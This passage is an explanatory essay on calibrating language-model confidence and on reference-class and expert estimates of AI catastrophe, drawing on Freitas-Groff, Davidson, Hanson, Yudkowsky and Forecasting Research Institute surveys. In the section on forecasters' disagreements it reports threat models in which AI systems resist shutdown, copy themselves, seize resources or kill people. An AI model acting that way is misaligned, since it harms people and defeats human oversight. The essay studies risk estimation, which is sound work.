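Olmo3 was the only one of the eight with a larger error in English. Outside English, LLaMA3 was underconfident and Aya was overconfident, so a correction for one would make the other's error worse. A model can also have a small error in a language it handles poorly. LLaMA3's error in Yoruba was only 8.2 points, but it got 27% of the questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

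Calibration also depends on how difficult the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six question sets. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but they were underconfident on easy sets, such as school science questions, and overconfident on hard ones, such as logic puzzles from the law school admission test. Some of this pattern is automatic, because if confidence varies less than accuracy from one set to another, it will be too high where accuracy is low.

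Michael and colleagues therefore built a test whose difficulty they knew in advance. The test gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years. The correct probability comes from American life tables. This is much like Venn's question about John Smith, and it has a definite answer because the test fixes the reference class as people of that sex who have reached that age. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. The five reasoning models did much better over the whole test, with an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six.

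A model's confidence also depends on whose answer it seems to be judging. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, six open models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in answers presented as their own, depending on how they were asked for their confidence. Their calibration was also 10 to 26 points worse on those answers. A correction fitted to one presentation would therefore not suit the other.

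Questions can also be grouped by how many correct answers they have. Suppose we ask a model for a city in Italy, and it names each of five Italian cities 20% of the time. It is always right, but its agreement score is 0.20. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that methods with excellent calibration on single-answer questions became badly miscalibrated when the test also included questions with several correct answers. Confidence fell more for larger models, which alternate among more of the correct answers.

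### Small classes and unreliable labels

Adding more classes to account for these differences quickly reduces the number of answers in each. Fedorova and colleagues had 4,126 MMLU questions for testing and 39 overlapping topics. Dividing each topic by one yes-or-no question about the reasoning and by ten levels of confidence gives 780 groups, with an average of about eight answers each. A rate of 0.5 from eight answers has a standard error of 0.18. In their own breakdowns, Fedorova and colleagues leave out groups with fewer than 20 answers, but even with 20 the standard error can be 0.11. Other studies have less data. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) uses 99 short-answer questions per model and, for long answers, only five claims that the evidence contradicted.

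More data would solve that problem, but not the problem of wrong labels. Someone has to decide whether each answer is right, and for open-ended answers this is often another language model. Suppose the true accuracy is *p*, and the judge accepts a share *a* of the wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of the right ones. The measured accuracy is then

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on both famous and minor treaties, and the judge rejects 5% of right answers on both. Suppose the judge also accepts 5% of wrong answers about famous treaties but 30% of those about minor ones, because it also lacks information about them. The measured accuracies would be 59% for famous treaties and 69% for minor ones, and multicalibration would reproduce this difference even though it exists only in the judge's labels. Zhou and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for their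 main tests because automatic measures of correctness often disagree, sometimes enough to reverse a study's conclusion.

Another model can also assign the classes, but the results depend on which model is used. When Fedorova and colleagues replaced Gemma 4 31B with the much smaller Qwen3-4B, adding reasoning classes to topics lowered the Brier score by only about 2% to 5%. On three of the four sets, they got better results without a labeling model, by using the length of the reasoning and how often it contained expressions such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think". So whether an answer belongs to the class "weighs several plausible answers" depends partly on which model sorts it. The class can still be useful as long as the same model sorts new answers in the same way.

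### When the questions change

The guarantees of multicalibration cover new questions only if they resemble the ones used for the correction. Detommaso and colleagues say as much about their own method, and add that it offers no protection against someone who writes questions in order to defeat it. Fedorova and colleagues tested what happens when the questions differ, by fitting corrections on each of their four sets and applying them to the other three. These are the Brier scores for five of the twelve combinations:

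| Fitted on | Applied to | Uncorrected | Topics | Reasoning | Both | Same score for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.185 | 0.128 | 0.130 | 0.139 |
| PopQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 | 0.139 |
| MMLU | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 | 0.166 |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 | 0.166 |

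Qwen3-8B answers 83% of MMLU questions correctly but only 21% of PopQA questions. A correction fitted on PopQA therefore lowers most scores drastically, which makes them far too low on MMLU. Corrections based on reasoning classes transferred between datasets much better than those based on topics. Using both kinds of class was better than using topics alone in all twelve combinations, and better than leaving the scores uncorrected in eleven.

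That is a low standard, however, because the uncorrected scores are very poor. In five of the twelve combinations, all involving PopQA, we would do better to give every answer the same score, the model's accuracy on the new set. Estimating that accuracy to within five percentage points would take only about 400 labeled answers from the new set.

Other tests in which the questions change give mixed results. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method that still did better than token probabilities when the language or subject changed. But a variant that was well calibrated on its own data did worse than raw token probabilities when moved from one set of math problems to another.

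*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studies systems that answer only when their confidence passes a threshold, chosen to limit the error rate. With a threshold set on Google searches, the system answered no TriviaQA questions. The paper concludes that the two question sets differ too much for a threshold to carry over. That conclusion seems premature, because the system also answered nothing when the threshold was set on TriviaQA alone. The problem may lie in the confidence score or the error limit rather than in the difference between the question sets.

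Corrections work better when they can adapt to a few examples of the new questions. Li and colleagues use 20 unlabeled questions to predict how to adjust the confidence for questions of that kind. On new mixtures of MMLU subjects, this gave Google's PaLM 2 a calibration error 16% lower than a standard correction did, although the method was trained on labeled questions from the same range of subjects.

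Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, trained a single calibrator on three models and ten classification tasks, such as detecting toxic comments. On new tasks and new models, it reduced the average calibration error by between 41% and 73%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error fell from 12.2% to 4.5%. The calibrator uses the model's results on labeled examples in the prompt, so it still needs some labeled examples from each new task.

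The model can change as well as the questions, since developers replace it every few months. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated. We therefore can't assume that a correction fitted to an old model will be cautious enough for its successor.

Some uses start with no labeled examples. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, compared ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's confidence with its success on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model's probabilities of success were far too high, but they were usually higher for the conjectures it went on to resolve. There was no earlier record of similar attempts from which to correct those probabilities. Researchers could now use the 87 results to correct the model's confidence on further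 conjectures in the field.

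## Which reference classes have been proposed for AI catastrophe?

A base rate for AI catastrophe has to come from other kinds of cases. Forecasters have used the extinction of mammoths, earlier inventions and car recalls.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected dozens of such records. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a person. Freitas-Groff asks how likely better-than-human AGI is to cause human extinction by 2070, and what share of the resources now available to humans it would come to control.

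### Species that met a cleverer one

People who worry about AI often compare our position to that of animals when humans appeared. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Freitas-Groff turns this comparison into a set of base rates by counting how many species died out after a more capable one arrived:

| Newcomer | Species counted | Share extinct |
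|---|---|---|
| Humans | Large animals, by genus | 67% |
| Humans | Large animals, by species | 50% |
| Humans | All mammals, projected over the next 100 years | 16% |
| Average great ape species | Large animals, by species | 6.3% |
| One predatory mammal brought to an island | Birds on the island | 0.58% |
| Average primate species | Large animals, by species | 0.11% |

Freitas-Groff gets the figures for great apes and primates by dividing the 50% for humans by the number of species in each group, 8 and 450. He divides because he knows of no other ape or monkey that has driven anything to extinction. Treating AI as a new primate instead of a new human therefore lowers the estimate by a factor of 450. He points out that humans are also the most intelligent primates, which may make them the best guide to something even more intelligent.

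The extinction rate also depends on the place. Between 62% and 80% of large animals died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. People who disagree about the risk from AI disagree, among other things, about whether AI would arrive suddenly.

The comparison with animals is also doubtful because humans killed them by hunting and by spreading disease, and AI might do neither. Freitas-Groff replies that both are ways of using an environment without regard for others living there, which is what people fear from AI. A more serious difference is that we design AI, whereas mammoths couldn't influence what humans would be like.

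The extinctions also took thousands of years, so the rate over a fifty-year period of human history would be near zero. But AI might act much faster than humans did. Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to calendar time and half to a timescale based on the amount of computation, on which fifty years is long enough for all the damage to occur.

### Displaced humans

A closer comparison might be with the earlier human species that *Homo sapiens* and its ancestors replaced. Scott Alexander uses it in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* to show how easy it is to produce an alarming base rate. He says that an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and that the successor has wiped out its predecessor each time, so the base rate of extinction is about 100%.

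But some of those predecessors may have evolved into their successors, which hardly counts as being wiped out. Neanderthals interbred with us, and it is unclear how far we caused the others to disappear. If *Homo sapiens* drove out one of about eighteen other human species, the rate would be closer to 6%.

Freitas-Groff also considered the displacement of indigenous peoples, citing a projection that 90% of minority languages will disappear. He left this class out because many of the people joined another society and did not die. That is reasonable if the question is about extinction, but there is more reason to include the class if catastrophe also covers humanity surviving under the control of AI. The base rate therefore depends on how we define catastrophe as well as on which cases we count.

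### Recalls and accidents

An industrial accident sounds a lot like an AI catastrophe, in that people build something, lose control of it and get hurt. Freitas-Groff's reference classes include defective products and harmful incidents involving existing AI, but not factory explosions.

In the United States, 58.5% of car models are recalled within fifty years of production, and 8.2% have a recall that involves a risk of death. Yet he puts the chance that a car's owner dies because of a defective part at about 4 in 100 million. The estimate for AI catastrophe therefore depends heavily on whether we compare it to a recall or to a death. Recalls are also an awkward measure because they become more common as a society becomes more careful.

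Freitas-Groff used AI incidents as a reference class. He took the deaths recorded in a public database and tried to extrapolate to an incident that kills eight billion people. The chance of such an incident is effectively zero if the number of deaths follows a bell curve, but as high as 1 in 10,000 per year if it follows a Pareto distribution, which makes huge events more likely. Neither curve passes a statistical test of fit, since the database contained at most a few dozen incidents in which AI had killed anyone. He calls the class uninformative about extinction, and adds that more powerful systems would presumably do more damage than those in the database.

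### Inventions that did not kill everyone

Alexander's other base rate, drawn from the history of technology, is more reassuring. People have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, so by this base rate the chance that the next one will is about 0%. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* likewise argues that estimates should start from zero because the base rate for human extinction is zero.

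However, a rate of zero in a short record doesn't justify a probability of zero. If we had seen the sun rise only three times, we shouldn't be certain that it will rise tomorrow. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. Suppose that each trial has the same unknown chance of producing the event, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. After *n* trials in which the event happened *s* times, the probability that it happens on the next trial is

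(s + 1)/(n + 2).

This is the same calculation as for the Byzantine coins, with a prior mean of 0.5 and a strength of two observations. For human extinction *s* is 0, which leaves 1/(n + 2). We can apply this to three records:

| Record without a catastrophe | Chance on the next trial | Chance in the next fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| 70 years of AI research | 1 in 72 per year | 41% |
| 20 major technologies | 1 in 22 for the next technology | Depends on how many appear |
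| 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | About 1 in 300,000 per year | 0.017% |

The figures in the middle column have different units. The 1 in 22 is per technology and covers everything that technology might ever do, while the 1 in 72 is per year. To compare them, we would need to know how often a major technology appears and how long it stays dangerous.

The other two rows are both in years, so we can convert them to probabilities over the same period. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the next *k* trials, after *n* without any, is k/(n + k + 1). Over fifty years, the shorter record gives a probability about 2,500 times as high as the longer one, mainly because it is short. The longer record consists almost entirely of years without AI, so it is mostly evidence about natural dangers.

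The 41% figure is hard to take seriously because Laplace's rule starts with a 50% chance that the event happens on the first trial. Someone who had applied the rule at the start of AI research would have estimated a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year and about a 99% chance within seventy years.

Freitas-Groff uses a slightly different prior, under which the chance after *n* harmless inventions is 1/(2n + 2). He went through a list of historic inventions and picked those he could imagine leading to something like extinction. For a fifty-year estimate, his counts come to about 81 such inventions, which gives 0.6%. Grouping similar inventions together leaves about nine categories, which gives 5%. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on whether, say, two kinds of bomb count as one invention or two.

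He also calculates that, with nine categories, the risk in each could have been about 40% without making our survival very surprising. At that level, the chance of surviving all nine would be 1%. The record therefore rules out much less than one might expect.

### What survivors can observe

Even that calculation assumes we could have observed the other outcome, but if an earlier invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it.

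If a thousand civilizations each develop 20 major technologies, and each technology has a 20% chance of destroying its inventors, about 12 civilizations survive. If the chance is 0.1% instead, about 980 survive. Historians in both groups of survivors find the same record of 20 technologies and no extinctions. If they use Laplace's rule, they all estimate the risk of the next technology at 1 in 22, which is less than a quarter of the true risk in the first group and about 45 times the true risk in the second.

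People disagree about whether a survivor may still treat survival as evidence of safety. If she regards herself as a random survivor from the two groups combined, she should conclude she is probably in the safer one, since it has about 80 times as many survivors. If she thinks she could only have found herself among survivors, her survival gives her no reason to favor either group.

We can partly avoid the difficulty by using reference classes whose failures we can observe. Freitas-Groff lists figures from Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies extinction risks. Judging by how long extinct species lasted, the yearly risk of extinction was about 5 in a million for Neanderthals, 0.6 in a million for *Homo erectus* and 1 in a million for a typical mammal. Laplace's rule gives 3.3 in a million for *Homo sapiens*, which is within that range, so the selection of survivors hasn't obviously distorted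 the figure. No similar comparison is available for AI, because we have found no evidence of anyone else who built it.

Freitas-Groff also has a class of known threats to humanity, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. Its average probability is the lowest of all his classes, at about 0.005% over fifty years. He suspects this is too low for AI, because it is hard to kill everyone by accident, but AI might be pursuing a goal.

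### From many classes to one range

These are Freitas-Groff's results for extinction over fifty years:

| Class | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.61% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| AI incidents | 0 to 0.52% | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Product defects | Nearly 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |
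| All classes | | 3.8% | 0.032% |

(His summary gives 0.10% as the maximum for AI incidents, but that is the figure for ten years. Fifty years at his highest annual rate makes 0.52%.)

In both kinds of mean, he gives the most weight to the species, the next most to the known threats and much less to the rest. He reduces the weight of estimates that largely repeat one another, and otherwise relies on his sense of which classes are informative.

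The last row shows that the choice of mean matters more than most of the choices between classes. An arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest numbers, but very small numbers can pull a geometric mean down sharply. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but their geometric mean is about 0.1%. Freitas-Groff reports both, and concludes that the probability of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes.

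Only one of these reference classes, large animals that met humans, suggests a probability of extinction well above one half. Someone who is nearly certain of extinction therefore has to rely heavily on that comparison or on arguments that don't use reference classes. Freitas-Groff also concludes that the risk is likely enough that the case for considering it doesn't depend on its enormous stakes alone. He calls his numbers a rough starting point and encourages readers to adjust them.

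But we can't check the weights against data, as we could with the language model's fifty topics. We would need several past AI catastrophes and near misses to compare with the rates for mammoths, asteroids and cars.

Freitas-Groff estimates that AI would control 5% to 60% of resources, with a mean of 16% or 26% depending on the method. He uses some of the same classes and some new ones. Humans use about half of the world's land, although they and their livestock make up only 4% of animal biomass. Governments and companies are in a sense more intelligent than any one person, and government spending equals 44% of the American economy. He also extends forecasts of automation, including one in which machines do 69% of the work activities of 2017 within fifty years.

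The 5% to 60% range combines shares of resources with probabilities that a technology transforms the world, so it is not the probability of a catastrophe. It also covers outcomes that aren't catastrophes, since an AI system that ran half of the economy and did exactly what people wanted would count as controlling half of it. The range is higher than the one for extinction partly because inventions have transformed the world several times but never ended it.

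### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson tried to make such choices in a more disciplined way in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He asked when AGI will arrive rather than whether it will be dangerous, but he faced a similar difficulty because nobody had built AGI, so the record contained only failures.

Taking 1956 as the start of AI research, he counted 64 years without AGI by 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But in 1956 the rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, or 99% if the trials were months instead of years, though the evidence is the same.

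Davidson therefore replaced the rule with a family of rules that has four inputs:

- when to start counting;
- what counts as a trial;
- the probability of success on the first trial;
- a number of imaginary earlier successes, which controls how quickly repeated failure lowers the probability.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are *v* imaginary successes, the probability of success on the next trial after *n* failures is

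1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the version with N = 2 and v = 1.

The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson uses reference classes to choose it. One class is ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and another is technology that transforms work and society. He considers how often such efforts succeed in a given year and settles on a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the first-trial probability is 1 in 300 and the calculation starts with one imaginary success, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%.

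The definition of a trial still matters, because the amount of research grows from year to year. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, the 4% estimate rises to 8%. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to train the largest systems, the estimate rises to 15%. Davidson averaged over several versions, using weights he chose by intuition, and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

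The method excludes, by design, evidence about how capable AI already is. That evidence has changed enormously since 2021, so the 8% is no longer much use as a forecast. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the whole approach useless, arguing that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI. Davidson accepts that research isn't strictly a series of independent trials, but argues that his results depend on the inputs, not on that assumption.

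Still, he improves on Laplace by forcing forecasters to state a first-trial probability and defend it. We can see what happens if we try this for an AI catastrophe, with one imaginary success and each year of AI research as a trial:

| Chance of catastrophe in the first year | Chance over the next fifty, ignoring the record | Chance after 70 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 34% | 23% |
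| 1 in 10,000 | 0.50% | 0.49% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.005% |

Unless the starting probability of catastrophe is fairly high, seventy years without one barely change it, so the estimate depends on the starting probability we chose. Davidson could base his on technologies that people eventually built, but no technology has killed everyone, so we have no past cases to base this one on.

### Is there any usable class?

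The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is no suitable reference class for extinction caused by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe a spectrum of cases. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data chosen, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to classify, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is so unlike anything in the past that we can't estimate its probability from past cases.

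They list three reference classes that people have tried: the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these, they say, gives us any evidence about whether we will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They contrast this with asteroids. Nobody has seen an impact that threatened humanity, but we have observed thousands of small ones and can work out from them how often a large one should occur.

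Narayanan and Kapoor quote an earlier remark by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that supports the opposite view. In 2015, people were trying to predict whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had ever done. Tetlock observed that an exit could be treated as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. He thinks reasoning from such classes is useful even for events as surprising as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

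Tetlock is right that an event can be the first of its kind and still belong to many classes, and Venn would have said the same of any event. However, the classes for Greece include both countries that left international agreements and countries that stayed in them, whereas the classes for AI catastrophe include no human extinctions. Inventions, for example, have affected humanity without causing its extinction, and mammoths went extinct but are a different species.

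These classes still seem to tell us something. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the difference between AI and other cases as one of degree, and they accept that past disasters can offer qualitative lessons. What happened to the large animals is some evidence that a more intelligent species can be dangerous without meaning to be. The lack of a good class also would not show that the risk is small, since it would remove one justification for an estimate of 0.01% as well as for one of 10%. Forecasters could still use expert surveys or break the risk down into steps, but they would then need another basis for their numbers.

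### The dispute over the outside view

Psychologists use *outside view* to mean forecasting from the record of similar cases, and *inside view* to mean reasoning from the details of the case at hand. The outside view often works better. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished such work.

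The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for years about whether this lesson applies to AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list discussion, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive. An outside view requires many past cases that are nearly interchangeable with the new one. If we choose a reference class after we have a question in mind, and perhaps an answer, we tend to choose one that gives the answer we want.

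Hanson had suggested taking the class of events that somebody predicted and described as unlike anything before, and counting how often they happened. Hanson (2005) replied to Yudkowsky that people are strongly inclined to treat their problems as unique, and that the inside view is often so bad that even a crude outside view improves on it.

Hanson later proposed a more specific class. His IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* describes history as a series of abrupt jumps to faster growth. Animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. The human population then doubled every 230,000 years among hunters and every 860 years among farmers, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolated that after the next jump, the economy would double every one or two weeks.

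In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky compared this with a forum user's proposal to class the arrival of superintelligent AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly come true 0% of the time. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the origin of human design, after which nothing went on as before. He called this exchange of classes "reference class tennis". He likened predicting when a student will finish an essay to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already supplied many similar ones. He considered inferring the effects of AI from the invention of farming to be an argument by analogy, and objected to people treating it as though the experiments that support the first kind of prediction also supported it.

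Hanson answered in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single projection. He sees the two views as ends of a continuum and thinks the main question is how well tested one's concepts are. "Self-improving intelligence" lacks the long record of use that "economic growth" has. That is a fair point against Yudkowsky's forecasts, but it doesn't show that four jumps in growth are enough to predict a fifth.

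According to *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, the problem goes away only if people agree on the classes in advance, as they can when forecasting the cost of public projects. Agreeing in advance would also stop people from searching through many topics for a convenient class. It is less practical for AI, because the people who would have to agree already know which classes favor their side. Freitas-Groff is less worried about disputes over reference classes, because he thinks some classes are plainly better than others and it is useful to see which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

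Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposed in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people stop using the term. He had heard them apply it to extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and dismissing ideas that sound like science fiction, and guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He worried that people trusted these other methods because of the good reputation of reference classes, which the methods hadn't earned. One critical reviewer of the post replied that people misuse many good words, and that it would be enough to ask them what they mean. Another reviewer still found it helpful to distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms.

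Kokotajlo also separates reference classes from analogies, which have fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, the comparison with mammoths is probably an analogy, because the many species of large animal in the record all encountered the same newcomer, humans.

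## How do experts arrive at a probability of AI catastrophe?

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked several groups how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The main group was the institute's standing panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists (described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute also asked members of the public and *superforecasters*, people selected for their unusually accurate records on short-range forecasting questions.

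The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's probability of a catastrophe caused by AI in two scenarios. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
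|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To combine these into one overall figure, an expert would also need a probability for each scenario. We will know in about four years which row comes closer to the truth, but not whether the figure in its last column was right.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would become severe enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first.

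The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. AI accounted for about two thirds of the total risk in that scenario and about 30% if progress is slow. Experts disagreed about this share partly because they differed on what counts as an AI catastrophe, such as whether to include a virus that terrorists design with AI and that kills a billion people. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate.

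The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. For this question, forecasters can draw on past accidents and cyberattacks. They most often expected the event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

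### One percentage, many questions

Several other estimates from recent years are close to the 10% in the table, but they describe different events.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, meaning something like a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of such harm from at least one of them would be at least 85%. The institute's panel gave much lower estimates. Its experts put the chance of the smaller event at 62%, and the chance that it will happen by 2031, if it happens at all, at one in four, which together imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. The difference may be partly because the survey's list of risks includes unemployment and inequality, which can cost $100 billion without any single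 event.

Individual researchers attach different conditions to their estimates. According to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because the three did not all state the same period and assumptions, we can't tell how far they disagree.

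A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, again without specifying a date. The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the same question. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

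The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. They learned from much of the same text, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models are unlikely to have judged the question independently and that their agreement may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute had asked about AI catastrophe before, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers to humanity. (A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute gives the split the other way round, but it also counts 88 superforecasters on the AI questions.)

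Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, but nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had pointed out that such questions offer slow feedback and few good substitutes for it. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. It also gave prizes for good written arguments.

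Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. These were the median forecasts at the end:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
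| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. Hadshar reports that the five who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Dividing the extinction figures for 2100 by the catastrophe figures gives the approximate chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, which is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. That is not a large difference. The two groups mostly disagreed about how likely AI was to kill a tenth of humanity.

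Experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100, higher than the 2026 panel's estimate even assuming rapid progress. The institute recruited different people each time, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement regard AI as a leading danger. Choosing whom to count as an expert is a little like choosing a reference class, and it can change the median as much.

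Few participants changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, even though the institute paid them to persuade one another. In comments on the announcement, participants blamed, among other things, the format, which required them to argue in written threads. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten the details.

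### What do they disagree about?

The teams' written reasons, which Hadshar summarizes, are mostly about how AI could or could not cause a catastrophe. Worried forecasters argued that AI systems might resist being switched off or use up resources that people need, and that they could kill people with engineered diseases or by attacking supply chains. Skeptics replied that killing everyone would be extremely difficult because millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. Other arguments concerned whether people would give AI control of critical systems and whether safety research would keep up.

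Reference classes hardly appear in the summary. In the clearest example, some participants argued that the poor record of earlier forecasts is a reason to expect advanced AI later.

Perhaps the two groups simply expected AGI at different times. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
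| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

(The first row covers only the people who answered the later questions.)

Hadshar takes this to show that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate if they assume AGI. But the later questions asked about human extinction from any cause, not just AI. The median superforecaster in the tournament had already put that risk at 1% by 2100 without assuming AGI, and the median expert had put it at 6%. So the increase between the first two rows may come from the broader question rather than the assumption. The last row is more informative, because the experts' estimate is six times the superforecasters' for 2100 but only about twice theirs for 2200.

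The Forecasting Research Institute later studied this disagreement in 22 people chosen for their opposing views. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The participants spent dozens of hours on the project and learned to summarize each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly converged.

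The study also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. The best question was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Skeptics said, for example, that their estimate would rise to about 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030, so its absence would give them no reason to change their minds.

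Both the concerned group and the skeptics thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a wider set of disasters, including the death of half of humanity, within the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. So the skeptics think a catastrophe is possible. They differ mainly in expecting events to move more slowly, which leaves more time to respond.

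That expectation seems to come from a wider view of how fragile the world is. In the tournament, people who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, although the three would cause catastrophe in largely different ways.

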